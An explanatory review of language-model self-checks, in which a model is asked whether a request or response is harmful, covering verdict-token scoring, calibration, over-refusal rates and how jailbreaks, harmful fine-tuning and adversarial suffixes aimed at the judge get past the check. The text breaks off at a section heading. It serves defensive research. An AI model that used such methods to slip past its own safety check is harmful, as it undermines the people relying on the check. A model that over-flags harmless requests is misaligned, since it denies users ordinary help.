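# Language Models' Yes-or-No Harmfulness Judgements as a Safety Check, and the Effect of Instruction Tuning

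## What the self-check is and what it has to withstand

A self-check is a safety measure for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Software asks the same model that answers users whether a request, or the model's own response, is harmful, and shows or withholds the response depending on the answer. The check adds to the safety training that most commercial models already have. Existing safeguards fail often enough to make another layer attractive. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

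Suppose a user asks for the steps to open a spreadsheet. Before the model answers, the software adds a question to the end of the request, asking whether the query is harmful or harmless. The model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the software compares only the probabilities of those two words. If "harmless" gets 0.97 and "harmful" 0.02, the software removes the question and lets the model answer. Another user wants instructions for making a bomb and hides the request in a game where the model has to speak as a character without restrictions. The software adds the same question. If "harmful" gets the higher probability, the user receives a fixed refusal and the model never starts an answer. If "harmless" does, the request goes through, and the only remaining safeguard is that the model might refuse when it answers.

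*MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) puts the yes-or-no question after the user's request and also trains the model to answer it. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) instead pastes each finished response into a new prompt and asks a model whether the response is harmful, yes or no. That model never sees the user's request, so a disguise in the request does not reach it directly. When the question follows the request, the model reads the disguise and the question together. A provider can also use a guard model, a separate model trained only to classify text as safe or unsafe, but this requires running two models.

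### Base models, aligned models and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. In a self-check, the software reads the judgement from the probability of a particular word, called the verdict token ("harmful" or "harmless" in the example). Because the verdict is an ordinary next-token prediction, anything in the preceding text that shifts such predictions can also shift the verdict.

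A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. Developers use supervised fine-tuning, and usually also reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. RLHF rewards the kinds of response that people prefer.

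Supervised fine-tuning continues the original training on a smaller set of examples, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the training mostly corrects the places where the model gave the desired answer little chance. The formula is indifferent to content. The desired answers can be refusals, film-review ratings or, in the instruction tuning of a self-check, the correct verdicts on harmfulness questions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes all this cheap by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small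 set of added ones.

Results from base and aligned models should be interpreted separately, because a base model has not been trained to answer questions. Jiang and Pan did much of their analysis on LLaMA-2-7B, a base model, and repeated their main comparison on two small aligned models, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### Four attack templates

An attack template is a reusable wrapping that an attacker places around a harmful request so that the model complies. Jiang and Pan tested four, counting the bare request as one of them:

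- Direct request: the harmful request on its own, without any disguise.
- Prefix injection: the response has to open with a phrase of eager agreement, after which compliance is the likelier continuation.
- Role play: the model has to add the answer that an invented, unrestricted model would give.
- Refusal suppression: a list of rules forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain.

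For the prefix injection template, Jiang and Pan wrote the agreeing phrase directly into the start of the base model's response, but with the aligned models they only requested it in the user's message.

A template is seen if the defence's training data contained it, and unseen otherwise. In these experiments, only the direct request was seen. Unseen templates are a better test because an attacker can always invent a new template, and a defence that has learned to spot particular phrases will miss it.

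### Attacks through fine-tuning

Unlike a disguised prompt, a fine-tuning attack changes the model itself. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack in which the customer uploads a file containing some harmful examples, the provider fine-tunes its aligned model on the file, and the provider then serves a model that no longer refuses. The provider does not repeat the expensive RLHF afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the provider instead assumes the refusals will survive the customer's fine-tuning, which typically uses LoRA or a similar method.

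*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, substantially undermined its safety training. Jiang and Pan later fine-tuned a version of the same model on a news-classification task, with prefix-injected harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 15% to 54%. Accuracy on the news task also rose, from 83.5% to 91%, so a provider who checked only the customer's task would have seen an improvement. Customers can also upload harmful examples by accident, and even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse.

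Jiang and Pan's standard attack combines both routes. The customer's file holds 1,000 examples, of which 10% are harmful requests in one of the templates and the rest come from an ordinary task such as school mathematics. The template is "unseen" only in the sense that the defence's training lacked it. The customer's file contains it, so the model has already practised complying with that exact disguise when the harmful requests arrive. The effect is large for Booster, an earlier method that tries to make safety training resistant to later fine-tuning. On LLaMA-2-7B, it let 3.5% of direct requests succeed, and 63.6% of those with prefix injection.

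A self-check is possible here because the provider still runs the model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes an arrangement in which both fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model on new requests) happen on the provider's servers, and the customer receives only the results. The provider can therefore put its question to the model at every request, whatever the customer's file contained. By contrast, someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home can delete the check. Even on the provider's servers, the check is vulnerable because in Jiang and Pan's design the customer's fine-tuned copy answers the question, so an attack that damages the refusals may also damage the verdicts.

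OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026. Its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, although their existing fine-tuned models will run until the underlying models shut down. Google still offers self-serve fine-tuning. Customers who follow Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* upload a file and can choose an adapter size, which affects how many parameters the job trains. In Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the finished model runs on the platform's own endpoint, as a self-check requires.

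### Attack success rate and the two error rates

Suppose the check screens 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It labels 90 of the harmful requests harmful, a true positive rate of 90%, and 5 of the harmless ones harmful, a false positive rate of 5%. The ten harmful requests it missed go on to the model, which refuses four and complies with six. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a harmful output reaches the user, is 6%.

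A check that blocks everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without the false positive rate. Phute and colleagues had Llama 2 judge 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses of its own. In one version of the test, it flagged 96% of the harmful responses but also 42% of the harmless ones, including an answer to a request for the steps to open a spreadsheet. Blocking or refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a product that did it at this rate would be close to unusable.

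ASR also depends on who decides that an output was harmful. In most studies this is another model, the judge. It plays no part in the defence and only labels outputs for the experimenters, but it makes errors of its own, and they carry straight over into the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

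where $\alpha$ is the true share of attacks that succeed, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of both. Yet the measured ASR is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. The formula gives those results if the judge's two rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model's outputs and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. A table of results would show a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models.

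Two judges sometimes disagree without either making an error because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, they may define success differently. For instance, the comparison in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partially successful attack as a success. A stricter definition would give lower success rates for the same outputs.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* puts the chance of at least one success at about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 400. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly reports success for 1% of outputs has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts, even if every output is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack scored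 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 outputs from attacked models and found that the accuracy of common automated judges often fell to near chance. The sample was hard, because it included only outputs that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Jiang and Pan used a single moderation model as their judge. Its errors probably matter less for the low rates they report with a self-check, because a blocked request returns a fixed refusal that a judge should seldom mistake for harm. False positives are more likely to inflate the high rates they report without a self-check, and therefore the size of the improvement.

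### Representing, reporting and acting

The subtitle of *LLM Self Defense* is "By Self Examination, LLMs Know They Are Being Tricked". "Know" can mean several things here, and each meaning requires different evidence.

Saying that a model recognizes harm can mean three things. It can mean that the model represents harm, meaning that its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that tracks the harm. Researchers can test this by reading the activations, without asking the model anything. It can also mean that the model reports harm, giving the correct verdict token ("yes" or "no") the higher probability when asked whether a request is harmful. Or it can mean that the model acts on that report and refuses the request.

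A model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally without reliably identifying them when asked. Jiang and Pan found that their model's internal representations separated harmful requests, including disguised ones, from harmless ones. Yet when they asked LLaMA-2-7B the harmfulness questions without first training it to answer them, between 57% and 71% of harmful requests still succeeded after a fine-tuning attack, depending on the template.

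A model may also label a request harmful when asked, yet comply when given the same request directly. This is called the judgement-generation gap. A self-check is useful precisely where this gap exists, because the software withholds the response whenever the verdict is "harmful", even if the model would have complied. The software cannot compensate for a wrong verdict.

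## How the question is worded and the answer read

Researchers were questioning language models about their own output before ChatGPT was released. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) described a method they called self-diagnosis. They put a generated text in quotation marks, added a line such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and the word "Answer:", and compared the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

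The models tested, GPT-2 and T5, were base models. They judged sentences that GPT-2 had written, 20,000 for each of six attributes such as threats or profanity. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 reached 87.3%. The task was easier than judging ordinary text because half the sentences had the highest scores for the attribute and half had the lowest, according to Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.65 on a small sample).

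Schick and colleagues considered generating text normally and discarding whatever the model then flagged, but rejected this as inefficient and no help with a model that constantly produces bad text. Two years later, *LLM Self Defense* used much the same idea. It made more sense by then, because an aligned model rarely produces harmful text and a provider would seldom have to discard a response. Phute and colleagues told the model to respond with "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful" and read its written answer, whereas Schick and colleagues had read only probabilities.

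### Parsing a written answer

Software can search the model's written answer for the expected phrase. This works even when a provider hides the probabilities, and it lets the model explain itself before giving a verdict. But models do not always answer in the expected form. Llama 2 sometimes ignored the instructions, so Phute and colleagues sorted the answers into yes and no by hand. A live self-check needs an automatic rule for answers it cannot classify. Blocking them would stop some harmless requests, while letting them through would allow an attacker to pass the check by confusing the model enough that it answers in the wrong form.

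In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked 37 models to judge other models' outputs and return a verdict and an explanation in a simple structured format. Seven models, nearly all of them very small, failed to produce the format in at least 90% of their answers, although the texts in this first test contained nothing offensive. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, occasionally refused to judge harmful texts. When the question called for step-by-step reasoning, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly returned a readable answer for only 74–85% of the jailbreak examples.

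Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave slightly worse judgements on average, especially with small models. This matters when software reads the verdict before the model has written anything, instead of parsing a written answer. Asking the same model to review its first judgement reduced accuracy for nearly every combination of model and question. The dataset had 534 examples, labelled by one person, so small differences between models mean little.

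### Comparing verdict tokens

The other method skips the written answer. The software takes the probabilities of the two verdict tokens and computes a normalised score:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmful}) + P(\text{harmless})}$$

This is Schick and colleagues' formula with different words in it. In this notation, Jiang and Pan block a request when $s$ is above 0.5.

The score looks like a proper probability even when the model is unlikely to output either verdict word. Suppose the question ends at the question mark and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.50, "This" 0.30, various other words 0.16, "harmful" 0.03 and "harmless" 0.01. Then $s = 0.03/0.04 = 0.75$. The software records a fairly confident verdict of "harmful", although the model gave the two verdict words a combined probability of only 0.04. If "harmless" rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the score falls to 0.43 and the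 software allows the request.

The normalisation hides this completely. A model first computes a raw number, or logit, for each token, then exponentiates it and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. That total cancels out of the formula, leaving

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{harmful}} - z_{\text{harmless}})}}$$

where $z$ is a token's logit. Only the gap between the two logits counts. A provider who wants to know whether the model was answering the question at all has to look separately at the sum $P(\text{harmful}) + P(\text{harmless})$.

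The wording can increase that sum. Jiang and Pan's full question is "Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100%". The odd ending, which they call an anchor, makes a verdict the natural next word. In the 2021 experiments, the words "Question:" and "Answer:" may have had a similar effect. Removing them severely reduced the accuracy of almost every model, while removing the quotation marks around the text reduced it only slightly.

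A score also lets the provider choose a threshold other than 0.5. Imagine four harmful requests with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30, and four harmless ones with 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02:

| Block when the score is above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In this example 0.70 is simply better than 0.50, but finding that out requires labelled examples. Schick and colleagues used 2,000 of them to set their threshold. Disguising a harmful request may also shift its score. If so, a threshold that suits ordinary traffic will be wrong for disguised requests, which are the most important to catch.

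### Order and wording

Phute and colleagues tested whether the question should come before or after the text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each judged 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from each model. When Llama 2 judged its own responses, moving the question from first to last cut its false positive rate from 42% to 9% and raised its true positive rate slightly, from 96% to 98%. Their explanation is that a model becomes too cautious if it is already looking for harm when it starts reading.

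Llama 2 still judged other models' text poorly after the question was moved. Its false positive rate on GPT-3.5's responses fell from 80% to 38%, which is far too high for a product. GPT-3.5 was already 98% accurate on its own responses before the change, and was 99% accurate after it. The samples are small, and it is not entirely clear how many answers were counted. Some were probably left out, since 9% of 50 responses would be 4.5.

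Jiang and Pan also tried different wordings on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, after their standard fine-tuning attack. Asking "harmless or harmful" instead of "harmful or harmless" left every reported figure the same to the first decimal place. Dropping "It is 100%" raised the ASR from 2.8% to 4.3% under refusal suppression and from 0.1% to 1.2% under prefix injection. But they had already trained this model to answer the harmfulness question, which should make it less dependent on the exact phrasing. The results are therefore weak evidence about how wording affects models without that training.

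Wording can matter a great deal when the judge has not been tuned specifically for judging. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a prompt with the same definition of harm and used each to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the six models, and in this near self-check it labelled between 4.8% and 21.9% of its own responses harmful.

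Most of the variation came from rephrasing alone. Whether a version asked for an overall verdict or a claim-by-claim analysis mattered less than the choice of words within each kind. Some of the strictest versions described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while milder ones used "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version was right. Disagreement reached almost 40 percentage points for requests involving copyright, where people might disagree too, but stayed below 6 in every other category. A provider could therefore expect much steadier verdicts on responses about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime.

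Schick and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing individual words in their question made little difference. This may be because they used clear-cut texts and set a threshold from labelled examples, which can compensate for a wording that makes a model stricter overall. Zhang's judge gave verdicts without scores, so this adjustment wasn't possible.

### Leaning towards one answer

A model can also favour one answer regardless of the text. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave six aligned models about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, half of them harmful. The items included toxic remarks and immoral acts as well as dangerous requests. Each model chose between (A), flag the content, and (B), do not flag it, and Hu read the normalised probabilities of the two options. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the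 harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Llama may have favoured the "flag" verdict, the letter A or the first position, and these rates cannot separate the three because (A) always meant "flag" and always came first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated such effects in ten frontier models by asking about moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms. The forms varied in whether they asked if the model approved or opposed, whether "yes" or "no" was listed first, and whether the options were those words or neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed no clear preference for either word, but had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever the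 labels.

Reversing the options, as Jiang and Pan did, can rule out a preference for a position but not for a word or a verdict, because a model that favours the word "harmless" will favour it in either order.

The effect is largest when the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the probability of a given verdict under two opposite forms of a question as

$$P_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\frac{a \pm b}{w}\right)$$

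where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $a$ is the model's actual leaning, $b$ is the pull of the form and $w$ sets how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. Take $b = w = 0.2$. If the model is undecided ($a = 0$), the two forms give 0.73 and 0.27, which are opposite verdicts. If it leans strongly one way ($a = 1$), they give 0.998 and 0.98. Harmfulness questions probably behave similarly, although Huang did not test them. An undisguised request for a bomb recipe would then get the same verdict in any form, while a borderline request, or one whose disguise leaves the model in doubt, might not.

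Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" appears to depend on the model and the question, so a provider has to measure the bias for the combination it uses. Several results suggest a general preference for "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more negative answers with two options than with a continuous scale. In a self-check that asks "Is this harmful?", such a preference would lead to missed harm. But Llama 2 wrongly answered "yes" for many benign responses when Phute and colleagues put the question first.

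Liu, Huang and colleagues used blank inputs to expose such leanings in guard models.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covers nine guard models. Given a single space in place of a request, the original Llama Guard put a 75.5% probability on "safe". Given only the word "unsafe", which contains no request, it put 18.2% on "safe". Llama Guard was trained as a classifier, but a stray word could still sway its verdict.

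A blank input can also help correct the leaning. Contextual calibration divides each verdict's probability by that verdict's probability on a blank input. For example, a blank input might give "harmful" 0.25 and "harmless" 0.75, while a request gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The ratios are then 1.6 and 0.8, so the corrected verdict is "harmful", with a normalized score of 0.67.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to grade a request from 0 to 9 instead of answering with a verdict word, and averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities. It gets one grade for how malicious the request is and another for how benign, subtracts the second from 9, and averages the two. This cancels out a model's tendency to give high grades to everything. If both grades are 7, for example, the result is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, the middle of the scale.

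Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision freely and have a second model classify the statement. Two different classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the statements about moral dilemmas. This method still parses the answer, but with a model instead of a phrase search, and every check requires a written answer and a second model call.

### Whether the score means what it seems to

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the verdict is right: of all verdicts given with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ verdicts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compute

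$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct verdicts in a group and conf is its average confidence. If a model gives 100 verdicts, all with 95% confidence, and 70 are correct, the ECE is 25%.

Guard models do poorly on this measure. Across 12 datasets, the lowest average ECE that Liu and colleagues found was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses. Most of the models they examined gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. The scores were even less trustworthy under attack. On jailbreak prompts, a guard model called WildGuard classified well but had an ECE of 34.9%. Newer models can still be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers it tested, made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than the best-calibrated model.

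Hu found overconfidence in all six general models too. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the gap between the two logits by a constant $T$. For example, a gap of 4 gives a score of 0.98, which drops to 0.73 when $T = 4$. Temperature scaling cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it cannot change a verdict, because dividing the gap by a positive number never moves the score across 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B would still flag as many harmless items, but with less confidence. A model can also be well calibrated and still judge poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed more than half of the harmful items.

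Contextual calibration can change verdicts, but its effect on the expected calibration error (ECE) was mixed. For requests, it lowered Llama Guard's average ECE from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. For responses, it often raised the ECE.

Letting a model reason first can make its score less useful even if its verdict is good, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model reaches the verdict token. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guard models for text and images. In the one that reasoned, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between them could change few verdicts. With false positives limited to 1%, that model kept only about a tenth of its true positive rate. The guard model that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced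 to 1.5%.

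## How well models judge harm without extra training

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it usually includes few questions about whether a request is harmful. Aligned models can often answer such questions anyway, even about disguised requests that they fulfil. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured this judgement-generation gap by giving each of five aligned models 500 disguised requests, once to answer and once to judge.

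The disguises came from ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewords a harmful request and hides it in a harmless-looking task. In one prompt, the user wants help with a table whose "description" column is empty. The table's title is slang for mail fraud, and its rows are the steps. A GPT model judged whether each response was harmful, and "resisted" means the GPT model judged the response harmless.

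| Model | Labelled harmful | Resisted | Labelled harmful, but complied | Labelled harmless, and complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 0.2% |

If the models checked requests for harm themselves, the attack success rate (ASR) would fall from 92.4% to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.8% to 0.2% for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the poorest judge, it would fall only from 47.2% to 20.8%. The larger Llama judged harm much better than the smaller one but resisted attacks less often, perhaps because it was better at carrying out the hidden task.

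Some models' harmfulness judgements had little to do with whether they resisted a request. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 60% of the requests it labelled harmful and 38% of those it labelled harmless. Qwen2.5-7B resisted only 6% of the requests it labelled harmful and 14% of the others. Ding and colleagues link this gap between judgement and behaviour to a shift in the models' attention towards harmful words when they judge.

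*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 added, and found a gap in almost all seven models. Qwen2.5-72B again labelled 100% of the prompts harmful and resisted 21%. The two papers share a lead author and used the same attack, so this is probably the same result reported twice. *SDGO* also reports a separate test on 480 prompts from four attacks, used as a baseline for a method that trains models to act on their verdicts. Before that training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 21% of the prompts despite labelling them harmful, and Qwen2.5-7B complied with 62% despite doing the same.

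The two papers report very different results for DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside layers of fiction. Ding and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B labelled all of these prompts harmful but resisted only 34% of them. In *SDGO*, the same model resisted 98%. Both groups used ready-made DeepInception templates with requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and it is unclear why the results differ. Their ReNeLLM results are more consistent. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 53% of those prompts in one test and 40% in the other, and Qwen2.5-7B resisted 8% and 7%.

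### Tests with harmless texts

Neither measurement of the gap included harmless requests. A model that labels everything harmful would label every attack correctly. It would also show a large gap, because each harmful response it gave would contradict its own label. Qwen2.5-72B labelled all 500 prompts harmful, and the table cannot rule out that it would label harmless requests the same way.

At least one of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B, is prone to over-flagging. It flagged most of the harmless items in Hu's test, although that test used a different question. The question in *SDGO* may also have encouraged "harmful" verdicts, since it asked whether a request contained "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content". *SDGO* used 250 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), to count refusals, but did not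 report how the models labelled them.

Two studies from 2024 did test harmless texts. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used GCG, an attack that runs an automated search for a mostly meaningless string of text to add to the end of a harmful request. With such a string added, 95% of harmful requests succeeded against Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot. When Vicuna first judged whether each request was safe, none succeeded. Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-4 did equally well as judges in Vicuna's place, although using a separate judge is no longer a self-check.

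Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-4 each wrongly labelled between 0% and 2% of 100 harmless requests unsafe. But when Brown and colleagues attached an adversarial suffix to the harmless requests, GPT-4 labelled 68% unsafe and the other three labelled all of them unsafe. Vicuna labelled 91% unsafe even when the suffix was only the default text from which the search for an adversarial suffix starts.

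The models were therefore probably reacting to the suffix at least as much as to the request. A provider may find this acceptable, since ordinary users have no reason to attach such strings. But it makes the attack success rate of zero weak evidence that the models recognised harm, or that they would recognise it when disguised in fluent language, such as role play.

An attacker can also target the judge. Brown and colleagues built a suffix in which half the tokens were meant to make Vicuna comply and the other half to make it answer "safe" when acting as the judge. With this suffix, 59% of harmful requests got Vicuna to comply and passed the check, compared with 95% that succeeded without a check. The rate was lower partly because the combined suffix was worse at making Vicuna comply.

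Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, proposed that models might judge harm poorly because safety training gives them no practice in answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text is harmful. The training examples instead pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They tested an alternative, PARDEN, which has the model repeat its own response. An aligned model will usually copy a harmless response but refuse to copy a harmful one. Software compares the copy with the original using BLEU, a measure of text overlap, and blocks the response if the score is too low. Harmless responses averaged about 0.95 and harmful ones about 0.44.

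For comparison, Llama-2-7B was asked the plain question, and a threshold was set on the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. When each check's threshold was set to catch 90% of the harmful responses, the question also flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones, and repetition flagged 2.0%. If 100 of 10,000 responses were harmful, either check would catch 90 of them, but the question would also block about 2,455 harmless responses and repetition about 198.

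The type of harm made a large difference. When the harmful texts were mainly insults and threats instead of answers to dangerous requests, the question's false positive rate on Llama-2-7B's own output was only 1.8%.

The results fit the idea that the yes-or-no format is unfamiliar but do not establish it. The repetition prompt included worked examples, which account for part of its advantage over the yes-or-no question. The AUC is the probability that a check ranks a random harmful response as more harmful than a random harmless one. When the model repeated whole responses, the AUC was 0.95 with the examples and 0.94 without them, compared with 0.92 for the yes-or-no question.

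Mistral-7B, which Zhang, Zhang and Foerster describe as not safety-aligned, failed at both tasks. At the threshold that caught 90% of its harmful responses to dangerous requests, the yes-or-no question also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones, and repetition flagged all of them. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that training a model to refuse may also help it answer questions about harm.

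### Judging the finished response

Ding and colleagues also tested the *LLM Self Defense* method, in which the model judges its finished response, against seven attacks. Three were GCG, ReNeLLM and DeepInception. The others were AutoDAN and PAIR, which search automatically for prompts that work; GPTFuzzer, which supplies ready-made templates; and CodeAttack, which turns the request into a programming task. The table gives the ASR without and with the check for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

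| Attack | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 12% → 0% | 22% → 8% | 22% → 8% |
| AutoDAN | 96% → 2% | 94% → 28% | 60% → 6% |
| PAIR | 66% → 28% | 36% → 6% | 24% → 2% |
| ReNeLLM | 100% → 38% | 100% → 40% | 90% → 8% |
| DeepInception | 96% → 18% | 92% → 26% | 70% → 2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 52% → 2% | 24% → 12% | 30% → 0% |
| CodeAttack | 96% → 86% | 100% → 82% | 100% → 26% |
| Average | 74% → 25% | 67% → 29% | 57% → 7% |

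The check worked well against some attacks but barely worked against CodeAttack, except with Llama 3.1. This is probably because the response to a programming task is a program, and harmful instructions inside it can look like ordinary code. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster give a similar example, in which a model asked the yes-or-no question judged a Python script that installs malware "not harmful", but refused when asked to repeat the script.

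Some misses may also have come from parsing, because the software blocked a response only if the model's answer contained "yes, this is harmful".

The attack success rate in this experiment is a crude measure. It counts every response that contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, and every other response as a successful attack. The list of refusal phrases includes "As an", which can also appear in responses that aren't refusals. Ding and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o score each response from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

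The phrase count can be badly wrong. Without a defence, GPTFuzzer had an ASR of 52% against Gemma 2 by phrase count, but the average score was 4.76. If the other 48% of responses had been real refusals with a score of 1, the average could not have been higher than 3.08. Many responses that contained a refusal phrase must therefore have been harmful.

However, the two measures agree on the main result. With the check, the average score over the seven attacks fell from 4.01 to 1.67 for Gemma 2, from 3.68 to 2.10 for Qwen2.5 and from 3.20 to 1.18 for Llama 3.1. Under CodeAttack, it remained at 3.36 for Gemma 2 and 4.10 for Qwen2.5 but fell to 1.78 for Llama 3.1.

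A more capable model did not necessarily do better. The check reduced GPT-4o-mini's average attack success rate across ReNeLLM and DeepInception from 97% to 8%, but GPT-4o's only from 85% to 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 13% to 11%.

The check also blocked harmless answers. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, accuracy fell from 69% to 50% for Gemma 2, from 72% to 66% for Qwen2.5 and from 75% to 59% for Llama 3.1. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models mistook harmless material for harmful. If the whole drop came from blocked answers, the check blocked about 28% of Gemma 2's correct answers, 8% of Qwen2.5's and 21% of Llama 3.1's.

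Llama 3.1 also lost 11 points on school mathematics, which contains little that could be mistaken for harm, so its low ASR may come partly from a tendency to label any text harmful. This tendency can't fully explain the results, though, because Gemma 2 lost the most points on MMLU and still missed most of the CodeAttack responses.

### Judging and answering in one prompt

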